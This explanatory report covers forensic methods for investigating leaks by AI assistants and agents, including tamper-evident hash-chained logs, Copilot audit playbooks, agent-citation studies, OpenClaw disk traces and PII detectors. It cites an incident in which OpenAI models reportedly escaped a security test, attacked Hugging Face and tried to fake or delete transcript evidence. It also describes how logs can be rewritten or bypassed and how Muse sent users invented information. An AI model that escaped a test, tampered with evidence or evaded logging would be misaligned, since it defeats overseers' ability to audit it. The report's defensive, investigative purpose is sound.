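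Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, tested a version of this method on replayed agent sessions while shutting down and restarting the software that forwarded the logs. The true number of actions fell inside the estimated range in 269 of 277 runs. Theodoro had excluded another 23 runs because of data problems. If those runs count as failures, the result no longer shows that the method met the study's 90% target.

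The method can also fail without warning, because it assumes that an event missing from one log is no more likely than any other event to be missing from the other logs. In one simulation, the logs lost entries a fifth more often for actions that left no trace in the system's final state. The estimated range then contained the true number only 18.7% of the time, yet it was barely wider than before. This is a serious limitation for leak investigations. Theodoro's good result depended on comparing the logs with the system's final state, which would show a sent email or a changed record but not a file that the assistant had only read.

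### How a hash chain shows tampering

According to *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026), most agents write to a simple text-based log that a malicious add-on or tool can overwrite. The agent itself may also tamper with the log. Brömme (2026), in *A Black Box for Agentic Processes*, cites an investigation of a 2026 incident in which OpenAI models escaped a security test and attacked the company Hugging Face. The investigators documented attempts to fake, edit or delete evidence in the transcripts.

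The usual defense is a hash chain. A hash function turns any text into a short fingerprint of fixed length. The same text always gives the same fingerprint, changing even one character gives a different one, and nobody knows a practical way to find a second text with the same fingerprint. In a chain, the fingerprint of each entry also covers the fingerprint before it:

*h*ᵢ = *H*(*h*ᵢ₋₁ ‖ *e*ᵢ)

Here *e*ᵢ is the text of entry *i*, *H* is the hash function, and ‖ joins the two pieces end to end. The first entry has no predecessor, so it uses an agreed starting value. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) uses the word "GENESIS" for this value in a prototype published that January.

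This illustration uses three entries from the salary example, with invented four-character fingerprints. Real fingerprints from SHA-256, a common function, are 64 characters long when written out.

| *i* | Entry *e*ᵢ | Previous fingerprint | Fingerprint *h*ᵢ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:02 Employee asks about pay | GENESIS | 7c1e |
| 2 | 09:02 Assistant opens salaries.xlsx | 7c1e | a94b |
| 3 | 09:03 Assistant sends answer | a94b | 3f08 |

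Suppose an administrator later changes the file name in entry 2 to holidays.xlsx. An auditor who joins 7c1e to the altered entry and computes the fingerprint gets d512, which does not match the stored a94b. If the administrator replaces a94b with d512, the check fails at entry 3, because joining that entry to d512 does not give the stored 3f08. Deleting entry 2 or swapping two entries also causes a mismatch.

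The administrator could instead remove entry 3, leaving two entries that still match. The administrator could also change entry 2 and recompute both later fingerprints, which takes a fraction of a second because the hash function and the starting word are public. The new chain would pass every check. Ojewale and colleagues state that replaying the chain confirms that nobody has altered or shortened the log, but replaying alone can't confirm this if someone can rewrite the file. They do suggest signatures and outside timestamps for stronger protection.

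If the software never wrote entry 2, the answer's fingerprint would follow from the question's. Numbering the entries would not help, since the answer would receive number 2. Zhao gives a short proof of the general case. If the people being audited could have left a forbidden action out of the log without changing any record kept by others, the auditor would see the same evidence whether or not the action took place, so no check of that evidence could tell the two cases apart.

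A secret key makes a log harder to rewrite. In *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026), computing each fingerprint requires a key, so an intruder without it cannot rebuild the chain. The scheme was tested against five kinds of tampering, 100 times each, on logs of ten entries, and it detected all 500 cases. The deletion test removed a middle entry, so it did not cover removal of the newest entries. The key also offers no protection against its holder, who may be the administrator under investigation.

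### Anchoring the chain outside the organization

Somebody outside the administrator's control needs a copy of a recent fingerprint to catch a wholesale rewrite, and providing that copy is called anchoring. If the company in the example had sent 3f08 to its external auditor that evening, any rebuilt chain would end in a different value and the auditor would notice. One fingerprint covers the whole log up to that point, so the company does not have to share any of the text. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes an authorization system for agents that provides the latest fingerprint for anchoring, and suggests keeping it in storage that nobody can overwrite or in a public log. The system's chain covers digests of the sensitive content instead of the content itself, so an organization can erase old text and still verify the sequence.

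An anchor shows that the log existed in a particular form by a particular time. Anyone with enough access can still rewrite entries made after the latest anchor. Brömme also points out that a compromised logging system could suppress the real message and anchor a harmless substitute, which would pass verification.

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) measures the overhead of each layer of log protection and the tampering it catches. The recorder writes each agent action as a structured entry and chains the entries. It then computes a single fingerprint for each batch of 100 entries using a Merkle tree, a structure that lets an auditor check one entry without seeing the others. It posts each batch's fingerprint, combined with the one before, to a public blockchain. The researchers edited, deleted and reordered entries at ten positions in a log of 10,000 entries.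 They also tested a fork, in which the operator shows different people different versions of the log.

| Version of the recorder | Median time per entry | Bytes per entry | Edits and deletions caught | Reorderings caught | Forks caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text log | 20.3 µs | 272 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Structured entries | 6.0 µs | 476 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| With hash chain | 48.2 µs | 477 | 90% | 100% | 0% |
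| With batches | 48.8 µs | 512 | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| With public anchor | 47.6 µs | 512 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The chain missed one of ten edits and one of ten deletions because each was made to the last entry, which has no later entry to expose the change. Batching caught both, but only because the test did not alter the batch's stored fingerprints. There were no false alarms. An intruder with full control of the machine could delete the newest entries, and detecting that requires a copy kept elsewhere.

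The full system added about 27 microseconds and 240 bytes per entry compared with the plain log. The paper describes it as adding about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes, but these are totals. About one entry in a hundred took much longer, up to roughly 30 milliseconds, because the recorder was preparing a blockchain transaction, which a working system could do in the background. *AuditWeave* (2026), a similar recorder, took 93 times as long as adding items to a plain list in memory but still handled about 44,600 events per second on one processor core. A model usually needs tens of milliseconds or more to respond, so neither delay would be noticeable. Shaw's limit of about 58 decisions per second suggests that ensuring entries survive a crash takes far longer than computing their fingerprints.

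Ojewale and colleagues report no speed measurements or tamper tests for the January prototype, though they describe the effort of adding it to existing software as modest. By default, the prototype records fingerprints of requests and answers, which avoids storing much sensitive text. An investigator could use a fingerprint to confirm that a saved answer is genuine, but not to recover an answer that the organization had lost.

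Public anchoring need not cost much either. At one event per second, anchoring in batches of 100 leaves at most about 100 seconds of entries exposed between anchors. Bindschaedler and colleagues estimate that anchoring 100,000 events in batches of this size would cost $2.30 on a low-cost network built on top of Ethereum, or $6,885 on Ethereum itself. They did not test cheaper alternatives, and they accept that an organization auditing itself needs only a hash chain and storage that prevents overwriting. They consider a public blockchain worthwhile when two organizations are in dispute and never agreed on a neutral party to hold the fingerprints.

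They also state that completeness was not a goal of the design. If an agent's action bypasses the recorder, the log has no entry for it, and every check in the table still passes.

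## Can investigators establish where a disclosed fact came from?

Even with a complete and unaltered log, an investigator may not be able to tell how a fact got into an answer. To trace the fact, the investigator has to find a stored record that contains it, show that the record was in the model's input, and consider whether the fact came from somewhere else or the model made it up.

### Microsoft's sequence: scope, context, signal

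In June 2026 Microsoft published *See What Happened*, a playbook for investigating activity in Microsoft 365 Copilot and in Azure AI, its cloud service for companies that build their own assistants. Microsoft calls the method a scope–context–signal sequence. Scope covers who used the system, when, and through which service. Context covers what the system accessed, what data that access may have exposed, and whether the activity was normal for that user. Signals are automatic alerts, such as a warning of prompt injection. An alert often starts an investigation, but the investigator interprets it last, in light of the surrounding activity.

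One pattern in the playbook, as TechInformed describes it, begins with a credential-theft alert from Azure AI, which signals that a password or access key appeared in a model's response. The investigator would identify the service, the time and, if possible, the user. They would also check for changes to model deployments and for key listing, an operation that displays a service's access keys, within an hour of the alert. If key listing follows the alert, somebody may have used the exposed credential to get further access.

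The two events could also be unrelated, since administrators routinely list keys. Even if investigators find no key listing, under the playbook the organization should still deal with the exposed credential. The pattern mostly concerns what happened after the disclosure, and on its own it does not show whether the key came from a retrieved file, a tool result or the user's own prompt, or whether the string was a working key.

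Even the scope of a disclosure can be hard to establish. The playbook flags agents that people can use without signing in, because an investigator may be unable to connect the activity to a named person. It also treats more than 50 Copilot events by one user in an hour as unusual, but warns that heavy users and automated workflows can exceed that number. This check could catch someone extracting files in bulk but could miss a conversational leak, which may take only one event.

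### From an opened file to a disclosed fact

For Copilot, the playbook tells investigators to build a timeline of a user's activity and list the files, emails and calendar items that each interaction referenced. It calls this set the "blast radius" and suggests comparing it with the organization's data classifications. This is a reasonable way to identify what might have leaked, but it can greatly overstate the actual disclosure. If Copilot opened twelve patient files to answer a question about one patient, a hospital that treated all twelve as disclosed could notify eleven people whose details nobody saw.

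The overstatement arises because Microsoft's audit records name the files that Copilot accessed, not the passages it used. In the salary example, the evidence connecting the file to the answer would build up like this:

| Evidence | What it establishes | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Audit record naming salaries.xlsx | Copilot accessed the file for this request | Whether any salary reached the answer |
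| Saved answer | The employee received a particular figure | Where the figure came from |
| Saved prompt and earlier conversation | Whether she had supplied the figure herself | Whether a file or memory supplied it |
| The spreadsheet as it stood that day | The file contained the figure | Whether another source contained it too |
| Text of the retrieved passages | The figure was in the model's input | Whether the model relied on that passage or another one |

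The spreadsheet's date matters because somebody may have edited it since Copilot answered. An investigator who compares the answer with today's version could miss a real match or find a false one. The passages in the last row are often unavailable for Copilot. Without them, an investigator can still say that Copilot accessed a file containing the figure and then gave that figure to the employee. That is probably enough for many workplace decisions, provided that neither the prompt nor the other accessed files contained the figure.

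### When a correct answer is only a guess

Some agents also state which records they relied on. *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings* (Yun, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI readers could interpret such statements without claiming more than the evidence showed. The study used saved runs from AgentDojo Banking, a simulated bank for testing agents against prompt injection. The agents ran on GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Before each tool call, an agent had to explain what it was doing and list the inputs it relied on by short identifiers such as "in-3".

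A fixed rule selected one action and one value, such as an account number, from each run. Of 96 candidate runs, 64 suited the test. Two other models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 4.6, then read the evidence and answered three questions about each value:

- Did it appear in the user's genuine request?
- Which earlier records, such as files or tool results, contained it?
- Which of those records did the agent cite?

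The readers could also reply that the evidence was insufficient. The third question needs a table that translates identifiers into records, which the researchers supplied in some tests and withheld in others. If *H* is the set of earlier records containing the value, *B* is the set of identifiers that the agent cited, and *m*(*b*) is the record that identifier *b* stands for, the correct answer is

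*J* = *H* ∩ {*m*(*b*) : *b* ∈ *B*}

*J* contains the records that include the value and that the agent cited. Without *m*, a reader can still answer if the agent cited nothing or if no earlier record contained the value, which was true in 36 of the 64 cases. The other 28 cases required the table.

In one case, an agent was paying a bill. It opened a file containing the recipient's account number, UK12345678901234567890, and the log stored the result as "act-01.result". In its next action, the agent sent money to that account and cited "in-3", which could have meant the bill, the user's request or something else the agent had read. The evidence did not include the user's request, so investigators could not tell whether the user had also typed the number. The number appeared again in the transfer confirmation, but that came too late to be a source.

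With or without the table, Sonnet answered that the agent had cited the bill. The full record confirms that this was correct. But only the table linked "in-3" to "act-01.result", so Sonnet's answer without it was a guess.

In the 28 cases that required the table, the readers answered as follows:

| Reader | Table | Correctly declined to answer | Supported answers | Unsupported answers | Unsupported but right |
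|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luna | Withheld | 7 | 0 | 21 | 12 |
| Luna | Supplied | 0 | 21 | 5 | 0 |
| Sonnet | Withheld | 2 | 0 | 26 | 22 |
| Sonnet | Supplied | 0 | 24 | 4 | 0 |

Two of Luna's answers with the table were wrong in other ways. Without the table, Sonnet still found every earlier record containing the value in all 64 cases, so its difficulty was not in reading the log. Its mistake was to answer as if the agent must have cited the record that held the value.

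That assumption is usually true. In 24 of the 28 cases, the agent had cited at least one record containing the value. In the other four, it had cited only other records, and a reader could not identify those four cases without the table. An investigator in a real case has no complete record to check the guess against. If a payment had gone to a fraudster's account, a wrong guess could lead investigators to the wrong document and leave the harmful one in use.

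Scoring the readers only on whether they were right would hide most of this problem. When Yun and colleagues supplied the table, the number of Sonnet's answers that agreed with the full record rose only from 46 to 49 of the 64 cases, while the number that the supplied evidence justified, including correct refusals to answer, rose from 26 to 49. For Luna, agreement rose from 43 to 49 and justified answers from 38 to 49. Asking a second model for its opinion is also a poor check, because without the table both readers gave the same correct but unsupported answer in 11 cases.

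The agents' written explanations seem to have encouraged the guessing. In an earlier experiment on the same 64 cases, readers who saw only the tool log correctly declined to answer the citation question every time. After the researchers added the explanations and citation lists, Luna made 27 unsupported claims about citations and Sonnet made 28. Neither reader got better at finding the records that contained the value. Replacing identifiers such as "in-3" with meaningless strings reduced Luna's unsupported answers in the 28 cases from 21 to 14 but left Sonnet's at 26.

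The AI readers were still unreliable with the table, each giving 15 unjustified answers out of 64. Many of their errors with the table were naming an extra record or declining to answer when the evidence was sufficient. A simple program that searched for the value and looked up the identifiers made no errors. Without the table, it declined exactly the 28 cases that could not be answered, and with the table it resolved all 64. For questions this mechanical, an organization would do better to use the program and keep AI readers for paraphrases, which exact matching can't find.

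The experiment covers 13 tasks in one simulated bank, with no human investigators. The researchers removed the table themselves, so the results do not show how often real systems fail to keep one. In 18 of the 64 cases, the agent left out the citation list it was told to write. A citation is also only the agent's statement of what it relied on, not proof that the cited record caused the action.

### What an OpenClaw agent leaves on disk

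How much of this evidence a real agent keeps depends on its software. Gruber and Hilgert (2026), in *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, examined OpenClaw, an agent that people run on their own computers. They installed it on a virtual machine, had it perform a series of actions, copied the whole disk after each one, and compared successive copies to see which files had changed. They also read its source code. Most of the traces the agent left were in one hidden folder.

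| Evidence | What happens to it |
|---|---|
| Messages, tool calls and tool results | OpenClaw saves them in a transcript for each session |
| Deleted sessions | The software renames the transcript and leaves it on the disk |
| Files the user sends | Copies stay in a media folder |
| Memory | Text files hold saved facts, but earlier versions may be gone |
| Settings | Backup files preserve some earlier versions |
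| Running logs | The software deletes files older than 24 hours when logging starts up |
| The model's complete input | OpenClaw does not store it |
| The model's reasoning | The transcript has whatever the model's provider returned, often only a summary |

The transcript is more informative than a Copilot audit record because it can include the text a tool returned. If the agent read a payroll file and repeated a salary from it, the investigator may find the salary in both the tool result and the reply. Each result also includes the identifier of the call that produced it, so the investigator can match the two.

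A more serious problem is that OpenClaw does not store the complete input it assembles for each response from the conversation, instructions, memory files and other material. An investigator can partly reconstruct this input from the transcript, which shows changes the agent made to memory files with its own tools but not edits the user made in a text editor. In long sessions, OpenClaw also replaces older conversation with a summary and marks where it did so. A fact that appears before the mark may no longer have been in the model's input for later responses.

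A tool call that appears in the running logs but not in the transcript suggests that somebody edited the transcript. Investigators have little time to compare the two. A cleanup of old logs runs when the software starts, so restarting the agent before copying its logs could destroy the older ones.

A restricted fact in an OpenClaw transcript may never have reached the user. Transcripts include tool results and reasoning, and for some models the software shows the user only text marked as final, though it does not enforce this filter for others. Gruber and Hilgert therefore advise investigators to distinguish data stored on disk from what the user could see.

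Repeating the request doesn't reliably fill these gaps. When the researchers asked for a reminder, the agent sometimes created a scheduled job and sometimes edited a file of recurring tasks. An assistant that leaked a salary once might not leak it again, even with the same question and files. The study covers one early 2026 version of OpenClaw on one operating system, and the software changes quickly, so the exact file locations may already be out of date. The study also left out the computer's working memory and network traffic, which might hold some of the evidence missing from the disk.

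### Leak or invention?

An answer can look like a leak even though no source record exists. Reuters' *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (2026) describes internal company posts about Muse, Meta's consumer agent. According to the posts, Muse gave users made-up information about purchases and sent them chats "seemingly meant for other people". When an agent is known to make things up, a user who receives such a chat can't tell from the wording whether the other person exists. An invented message may still do harm, but it doesn't disclose restricted information.

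A case from August 2026 shows how hard it can be for outsiders to establish where a disclosed fact came from. A player of *Operation Octo*, a small computer game, asked Google's Gemini about upcoming content. According to InternetUA's *Gemini міг злити приватні дані з Google Docs* (2026), Gemini correctly named an unreleased character, "Vantage Tripod". The developer said he had never published the name and that it existed only in a private Google Doc. Parker's *Google AI Leaks Dev's Content Plans Hidden Inside Google Docs* (2026) reported the episode as a leak, while the headline of TechRadar's *One indie game dev is convinced Gemini just leaked information* called the situation "far from clear-cut".

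Google replied that it does not scan private content in Docs or Drive to train its underlying models, and that links to documents could enter its index only if somebody had previously opened and published them. The developer maintained that he had never sent the document to anyone. Both could be telling the truth if the name was a coincidence, or if it was available somewhere the developer had forgotten, such as in the game's own files. Google's denial covers training, but Gemini could also retrieve a document while answering. It should not be able to retrieve a private file for a stranger that way unless the file's permissions were wrong.

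The OECD's *Google AI Allegedly Leaks Private Game Content from Google Docs* (2026), an AI-generated database entry, overstates the evidence by treating the leak as harm that has already occurred. A matching name supports the developer's suspicion, but it does not show how the document could have reached the model.

Another developer, who uses the name kallico, then reported that Gemini's ideas for her game almost completely matched her private design document. She put the same questions to Claude, which had no access to her Google files, and got generic ideas unrelated to the document. This comparison is useful, but it changed both the model and the access to her files. A better one would put the same questions to the same version of Gemini from an account with no connection to the document. If she used an account with permission for Gemini to read her files, Gemini may have shown her own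 document to her, which would not be a disclosure to an outsider.

A screenshot would not settle either case, because it shows only what appeared on the screen. An admission by the assistant would add little, because a model can give a plausible explanation of where it got a name whether or not it has any record of the source. Gruber and Hilgert cite studies in which models' written reasoning often failed to mention cues that had shaped their answers. If an admission includes a detail that can be checked, such as a document title, an investigator can give it some weight after verifying that detail.

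### Weighing a match against coincidence

The investigator should start with details that would be hard to guess, such as an unusual name or an exact amount, and look for them in the source record. If only two of the answer's five details match, the comparison should still include all five. The investigator should then check whether the record was in the model's input, and whether the user's prompt or a public page could have supplied the same details. A complete retrieval record very often makes any calculation unnecessary.

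When it doesn't, a likelihood ratio can express how strongly a match supports a leak. It divides the chance of seeing the match if the model had the record by the chance of seeing it if the model did not:

likelihood ratio = *P*(match | model had the record) / *P*(match | model did not)

Suppose an assistant tells an employee that a colleague earns $87,450, and a restricted spreadsheet contains the same figure. The likelihood ratio is the probability of this match if the assistant had the spreadsheet, divided by its probability if the assistant was guessing. If plausible salaries run from $60,000 to $120,000 in steps of $50, a model guessing evenly among them would be right about once in 1,200 attempts. If it would report the figure correctly 90% of the time when it had the spreadsheet, the likelihood ratio is 0.9 × 1,200, or about 1,080. Investigators can multiply their earlier odds that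 the assistant had access by this ratio to get the odds after considering the match.

A salary of $90,000 would be much weaker evidence, because guesses tend to be round numbers. If the model would guess it once in 20 attempts, the ratio is only 18. The conclusion also depends on how likely access was to begin with:

| Odds of access before considering the match | Probability of access after a match on $87,450 | Probability of access after a match on $90,000 |
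|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1,000 (no known route to the file) | 52% | 2% |
| 1 to 10 (a possible permissions error) | 99% | 64% |
| 1 to 1 (an incomplete log suggests access) | 99.9% | 95% |

These inputs are invented, and the results are only as precise as the assumptions behind them. The calculation is still useful because the investigator has to state those assumptions to do it. Several matching salaries would strengthen the case, but the investigator can multiply their ratios only if the guesses are independent. If the company publishes its pay scale, for example, a model could use it to get many salaries right without access to the spreadsheet.

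An investigator can estimate the chance of coincidence by asking the same question repeatedly from an account without access. If the figure does not appear in 1,000 independent runs, its chance per run is probably below about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. This test can't exclude a leak through training, because every account uses the same trained model. For "Vantage Tripod", a suitable comparison would be an older model whose training ended before the developer wrote the document. Web search would have to be off, since the name has now appeared in news stories.

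How a case comes to light also affects the starting odds, because people post surprising matches and ignore the many guesses that miss. If 100,000 people asked chatbots about unreleased games and each had a 1 in 100,000 chance of getting a secret name by coincidence, there would be a 63% chance of at least one match. An investigator who hears only about that conversation should set the starting odds as they would for a conversation picked at random from the 100,000, before learning whether its answer matched.

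## How well does text matching find restricted content in saved answers?

Tracing a fact to its source starts from a suspicious answer, but an organization with a million saved answers may not know which to read. Text matching narrows them down by searching for strings, formats or phrases specified in advance, or by using a small trained model to recognize names and addresses.

### Patterns and checksums

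A regular expression describes a pattern of characters. One for payment cards might match 16 digits, with or without spaces between groups of four. Many harmless numbers fit the same pattern, so software often also applies a checksum, an arithmetic test built into the number. For payment cards, the Luhn test doubles every second digit from the right, subtracts 9 from any result above 9, and adds the results to the remaining digits. A valid card number gives a total divisible by 10. The number 4111 1111 1111 1111 passes with a total of 30, but about one in ten random numbers also pass.

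A string that passes a checksum may still not be a card number. *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels* (Hsu and Berlin, 2026) gives the example "Your order number is 4111 1111 1111 1111." Some systems therefore also require a nearby word such as "card". A strict checksum can miss a real card number if the assistant copied it with one wrong digit, and it can't test the four digits in "My credit card number ends in 4327."

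Patterns can also miss information written in formats their designers didn't anticipate. In *Safer Reasoning Traces*, Ahrend, Eder and colleagues (2026) put invented personal details into prompts for six models, got the models to repeat them while reasoning step by step, and ran detectors over the results. Simple patterns caught every leaked email address and card number, about half of the phone numbers, and only 25% to 38% of US social security numbers, depending on the model. The social security pattern relied on hyphens, so it probably missed numbers written without them. The patterns caught no names, job titles or company names.

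### Lists of protected values

An organization that knows which values it wants to protect can search the saved answers for them. For example, it might export every salary and account number from its own systems and look for each one.

Yashwant, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Redacting Personal Data*, tested a small version of this on 100 synthetic résumés. Their software had the name of each résumé's owner and removed it wherever it appeared. It also used patterns to find items such as phone numbers. Together, these methods removed 800 of 900 personal details. The other 100 were the names of people giving references, which were not on any list and had no fixed format.

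A list search also has to allow for different ways of writing a value. A search for $87,450 should cover "87450" and "87.45k", but it will still miss "just under 90 thousand". Common values produce false matches. For example, a search for an employee named May will flag every answer that mentions the month. An auditor can reduce these false matches by searching each answer only for values from the files that the assistant opened to write it. This works only if the audit log names those files, so the auditor should still search every answer for the rarest values.

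### Fingerprinting a document

For a document with no fixed format, the auditor can search saved answers for sequences of words from the document. Software puts the text in lower case, removes punctuation, takes every overlapping sequence of, say, five words, and hashes each one. The auditor can then compare answers with the document without holding a copy of it, although anyone who guesses a sequence can confirm the guess by hashing it.

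Suppose the confidential sentence is "The board will announce the sale of the Leeds factory to Norvale on 14 March." Its 15 words make 11 five-word sequences, from "the board will announce the" to "to norvale on 14 march". *PRISM* (2026), which describes a system for detecting leaks while a model is still writing, measures overlap as the share of the output's sequences that also occur in the source:

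overlap = |*S*(answer) ∩ *S*(source)| / |*S*(answer)|

Here *S* is the set of sequences in a text. Four possible answers give these results:

| Answer | Five-word sequences shared | Overlap | Overlap using three-word sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbatim copy | 11 of 11 | 100% | 100% |
| "Factory" becomes "plant" | 6 of 11 | 55% | 77% |
| "Announce" also becomes "confirm" | 2 of 11 | 18% | 54% |
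| "Norvale is buying the Leeds site, and directors plan to make it public in March." | 0 of 11 | 0% | 0% |

The paraphrase has no overlap, yet it discloses the buyer, the site and the month. Changing one word in the middle of the sentence removes five of the five-word sequences but only three of the three-word ones. Shorter sequences are therefore less affected by editing, but they match by coincidence more often because phrases such as "the sale of" are common. The auditor can discard sequences that also occur in public documents or standard templates.

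The share of matching text also depends on the length of the answer. If the assistant copied the sentence into a 400-word answer, 11 of 396 sequences would match, or less than 3%. It is safer to look for several matches in a row than to set a minimum share for the whole answer.

A language model can easily produce text like that in the last row. *Protecting De-identified Documents from Search-based Linkage Attacks* (2025) describes using one to rewrite documents so that selected word sequences no longer appear verbatim and nobody can find the originals by searching for those sequences. An assistant that summarizes or translates a document may have the same effect unintentionally.

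### Recognizing names and addresses

A trained entity recognizer uses the surrounding words to label words in a text as names of people, addresses or other categories, so it can find a name that nobody listed. When Yashwant and colleagues added a recognizer from spaCy, an open-source language library, their software also found the 100 missing names. The test was easy because the résumés were short, had the same layout and used only five reference names. Even so, the researchers had to write an exclusion list to stop the recognizer from labeling the "jack" in "pallet jack" as a person's name.

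Presidio, a widely used open-source tool that Microsoft originally developed, combines patterns with a recognizer. Its published results vary widely. In *Towards Fair and Efficient De-identification* (2026), it had 91% recall and 61% precision on clinical notes. In *PIIBench* (2026), which combines several datasets and counts a detection only if its boundaries and type exactly match the label, it had 13% recall and 15% precision. An organization would need to test Presidio on a labelled sample of its own answers before relying on either set of results.

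### REDACT: where detectors fail

*REDACT* (Vats, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark for finding out which kinds of personal detail a detector misses. It has 13,427 synthetic records in 25 languages and nine scripts, with 324,078 labelled details of 51 types. A language model wrote the records following a plan that varied nine features, including subject, format, length and language. Covering every combination would have taken nearly 10.9 million records, so the plan instead covered every pair of values, such as Hindi with a chat transcript. After quality checks, the records still covered 98.2% of the pairs.

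The researchers also labelled each detail by sensitivity and by how completely the text disclosed it. The most sensitive group includes health, religion, sexual orientation, criminal offences and dates of birth. Card numbers and passwords are in the middle group. They then ran five detectors on 1,000 of the records, 40 in each language:

| Detector | Overall F1 | Recall on the most sensitive details |
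|---|---|---|
| Presidio | 0.195 | 0.07 |
| GLiNER, a small recognizer | 0.320 | 0.42 |
| OpenAI Privacy Filter, a larger recognizer | 0.512 | 0.57 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.597 | 0.74 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.636 | 0.77 |

F1 combines precision *P* and recall *R* into one number, 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*). The overall F1 here gives every detail equal weight, so good results on common details can hide failure on a few sensitive ones. Suppose a detector finds 90% of 900 ordinary details and 7% of 100 sensitive ones. Its overall recall is still 82% (817 of 1,000). Presidio's overall score was already poor, but you couldn't tell from it that Presidio did worst on the most sensitive details, where the other four tools did best.

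Presidio found 23% of details written out in full, 7% of obfuscated ones and 2% of partial ones, such as "J. Smith" or the last four digits of a social security number. GPT-4.1 found 78% of the partial details and Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 84%. The result for obfuscated details matters less to a leak audit because many of them are masks such as "[NAME]", which don't reveal a name.

The gap on sensitive details may be smaller in real answers. Vats and colleagues acknowledge that generated text may state a religion or an illness unusually clearly, which would help the language models. People who checked the labels also found sensitivity the hardest label to agree on. But a diagnosis has no fixed format for a pattern to match, so the test is unlikely to be the only reason Presidio does poorly on sensitive details.

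### Searching a million answers

Small recognizers are a compromise between patterns and large language models. *GLiNER Guard* (Minko, Sadiekh and Kokuykin, 2026) describes a model with 147 million parameters that checks a text for personal data and unsafe content in one pass. On a single Nvidia A100 graphics processor, it handled 193.6 requests per second, or a million in about 86 minutes. The researchers trained it on passages of at most 384 tokens (words or pieces of words), so an auditor would probably have to split longer answers, which adds time.

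Published speeds for other methods give these rough times for a million short texts. The tests used different texts and hardware, so only the large differences are meaningful.

| Method | Hardware | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Patterns and a known name (Yashwant and colleagues) | One workstation, no graphics processor | 3 minutes |
| The same, plus spaCy for other names | Same | 3.7 hours |
| Presidio | Same | 10.4 hours |
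| GLiNER Guard (Minko and colleagues) | One A100 | 1.4 hours |
| Cisco's small recognizer (Hsu and Berlin) | One RTX PRO 6000 | 4.7 hours |
| OpenAI Privacy Filter | Same | 46 hours |

If a graphics processor rents for $2 an hour, even the last row costs less than $100. Large language models take longer. In the clinical-notes test, one with 8 billion parameters processed 423 words per second, compared with 4,931 for Presidio. At those speeds, a million 100-word answers would take the model about 66 hours and Presidio about 5.6.

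GLiNER Guard still needs to be combined with pattern matching. In the full system that Minko and colleagues tested on synthetic Russian texts, the model found only names and addresses, with F1 scores of 76% and 66%. Patterns handled everything else, scoring 100% on email addresses but only 50% on passport numbers. On a separate set of legal and medical texts, GLiNER Guard found 66–74% of names, fewer than Presidio's 79–80%, but it found 81–89% of identification numbers, compared with Presidio's 34–39%.

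Ahrend and colleagues compared patterns directly with a related recognizer, GLiNER2, and with two language models. Their risk-weighted F1 counts a card or social security number nine times as heavily as a name:

| Detector | Recall | Risk-weighted F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Patterns | 0.41 | 0.63 |
| GLiNER2 | 0.56 | 0.84 |
| o4-mini | 0.49 | 0.68 |
| Claude Opus | 0.85 | 0.74 |

GLiNER2's recall of 0.56 is inconsistent with the paper's detailed results, which give it 0.90 to 0.99 for every model tested. Based on the 0.56 figure, Claude Opus appears to have found the most details, while GLiNER2 was better on the riskiest ones. If the detailed results are right, GLiNER2 also found more details than Claude Opus overall. The test counted only verbatim leaks, so it does not show that a small recognizer could replace a language model for finding paraphrased ones.

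Reading the flagged answers may take longer than running the search. Hsu and Berlin set each detector to wrongly flag at most 0.1% of 100,000 real chatbot conversations for each category of personal data. With their 12 categories, that would allow up to 12,000 false flags in a million answers, which would take a person 100 hours to read at 30 seconds each. At this setting, their detector found 98% of the card numbers in one dataset, while two larger recognizers found 69% and 57%.

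These rates depend heavily on what counts as a correct answer. The same detector found 92% of social security numbers under Hsu and Berlin's own labels but only 24% under the dataset's original labels, many of which marked numbers with nothing nearby to indicate what they were. Precision also depends on the labels. Uppala (2026), in *OpenAI Privacy Filter*, measured a precision of only 31–32% for that tool on legal and medical texts. But Minko and colleagues point out that the labels in this dataset cover only the author's own details, so many apparent false alarms may be real details about other people.

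### Evidence that other people can check

Matching is especially useful when an organization has to justify its findings to a court or regulator. Ahrend and colleagues note that patterns are easy to audit and explain. An investigator can print the pattern in a report, and an opposing expert who runs it on the same answers will get the same matches. For a fingerprint match, the report can show the document and the answer side by side.

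An organization can also rerun a saved version of a trained recognizer, but it is much harder to explain why the recognizer labelled one word as a name and not another. The organization could reasonably use a recognizer or language model to find suspicious answers, then rely on exact matches with the source record as evidence wherever they exist.

### What matching can't find

A business secret may have no format for a pattern to match. For example, "We can't keep the Leeds line open past Christmas" contains no account number, personal name or protected figure. A fingerprint would find it only if the company had identified the source document in advance and the assistant had kept its wording. In *AgentLeak*, searches for planted strings and patterns missed most of the leaks because most were paraphrases. Dangerous instructions can be even harder to find, because there may be no source document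 to fingerprint.

A match also can't show whether the recipient was entitled to the information. A search for salaries that ignored the access rules would probably return mostly legitimate answers to payroll staff.

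## How well do AI judges find paraphrased or implied disclosures?

An AI judge is a language model that reads a saved answer and decides whether it discloses restricted content. It can recognize a paraphrased secret, which text matching can't, and sometimes one that the answer only implies. In published tests, its success depends largely on whether the researchers told it what the secret was.

### Setting up a judge

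In the earlier example, the assistant's answer paraphrased the confidential sentence about the Leeds factory: "Norvale is buying the Leeds site, and directors plan to make it public in March." To check it, an auditor would give the judge the answer, the user's question and a list of protected facts: the factory is for sale, Norvale is the buyer, and the board will announce the sale on 14 March. The instructions would define a disclosure and ask for a separate verdict on each fact. A good judge should report that the answer discloses the first two facts and the month of the third.

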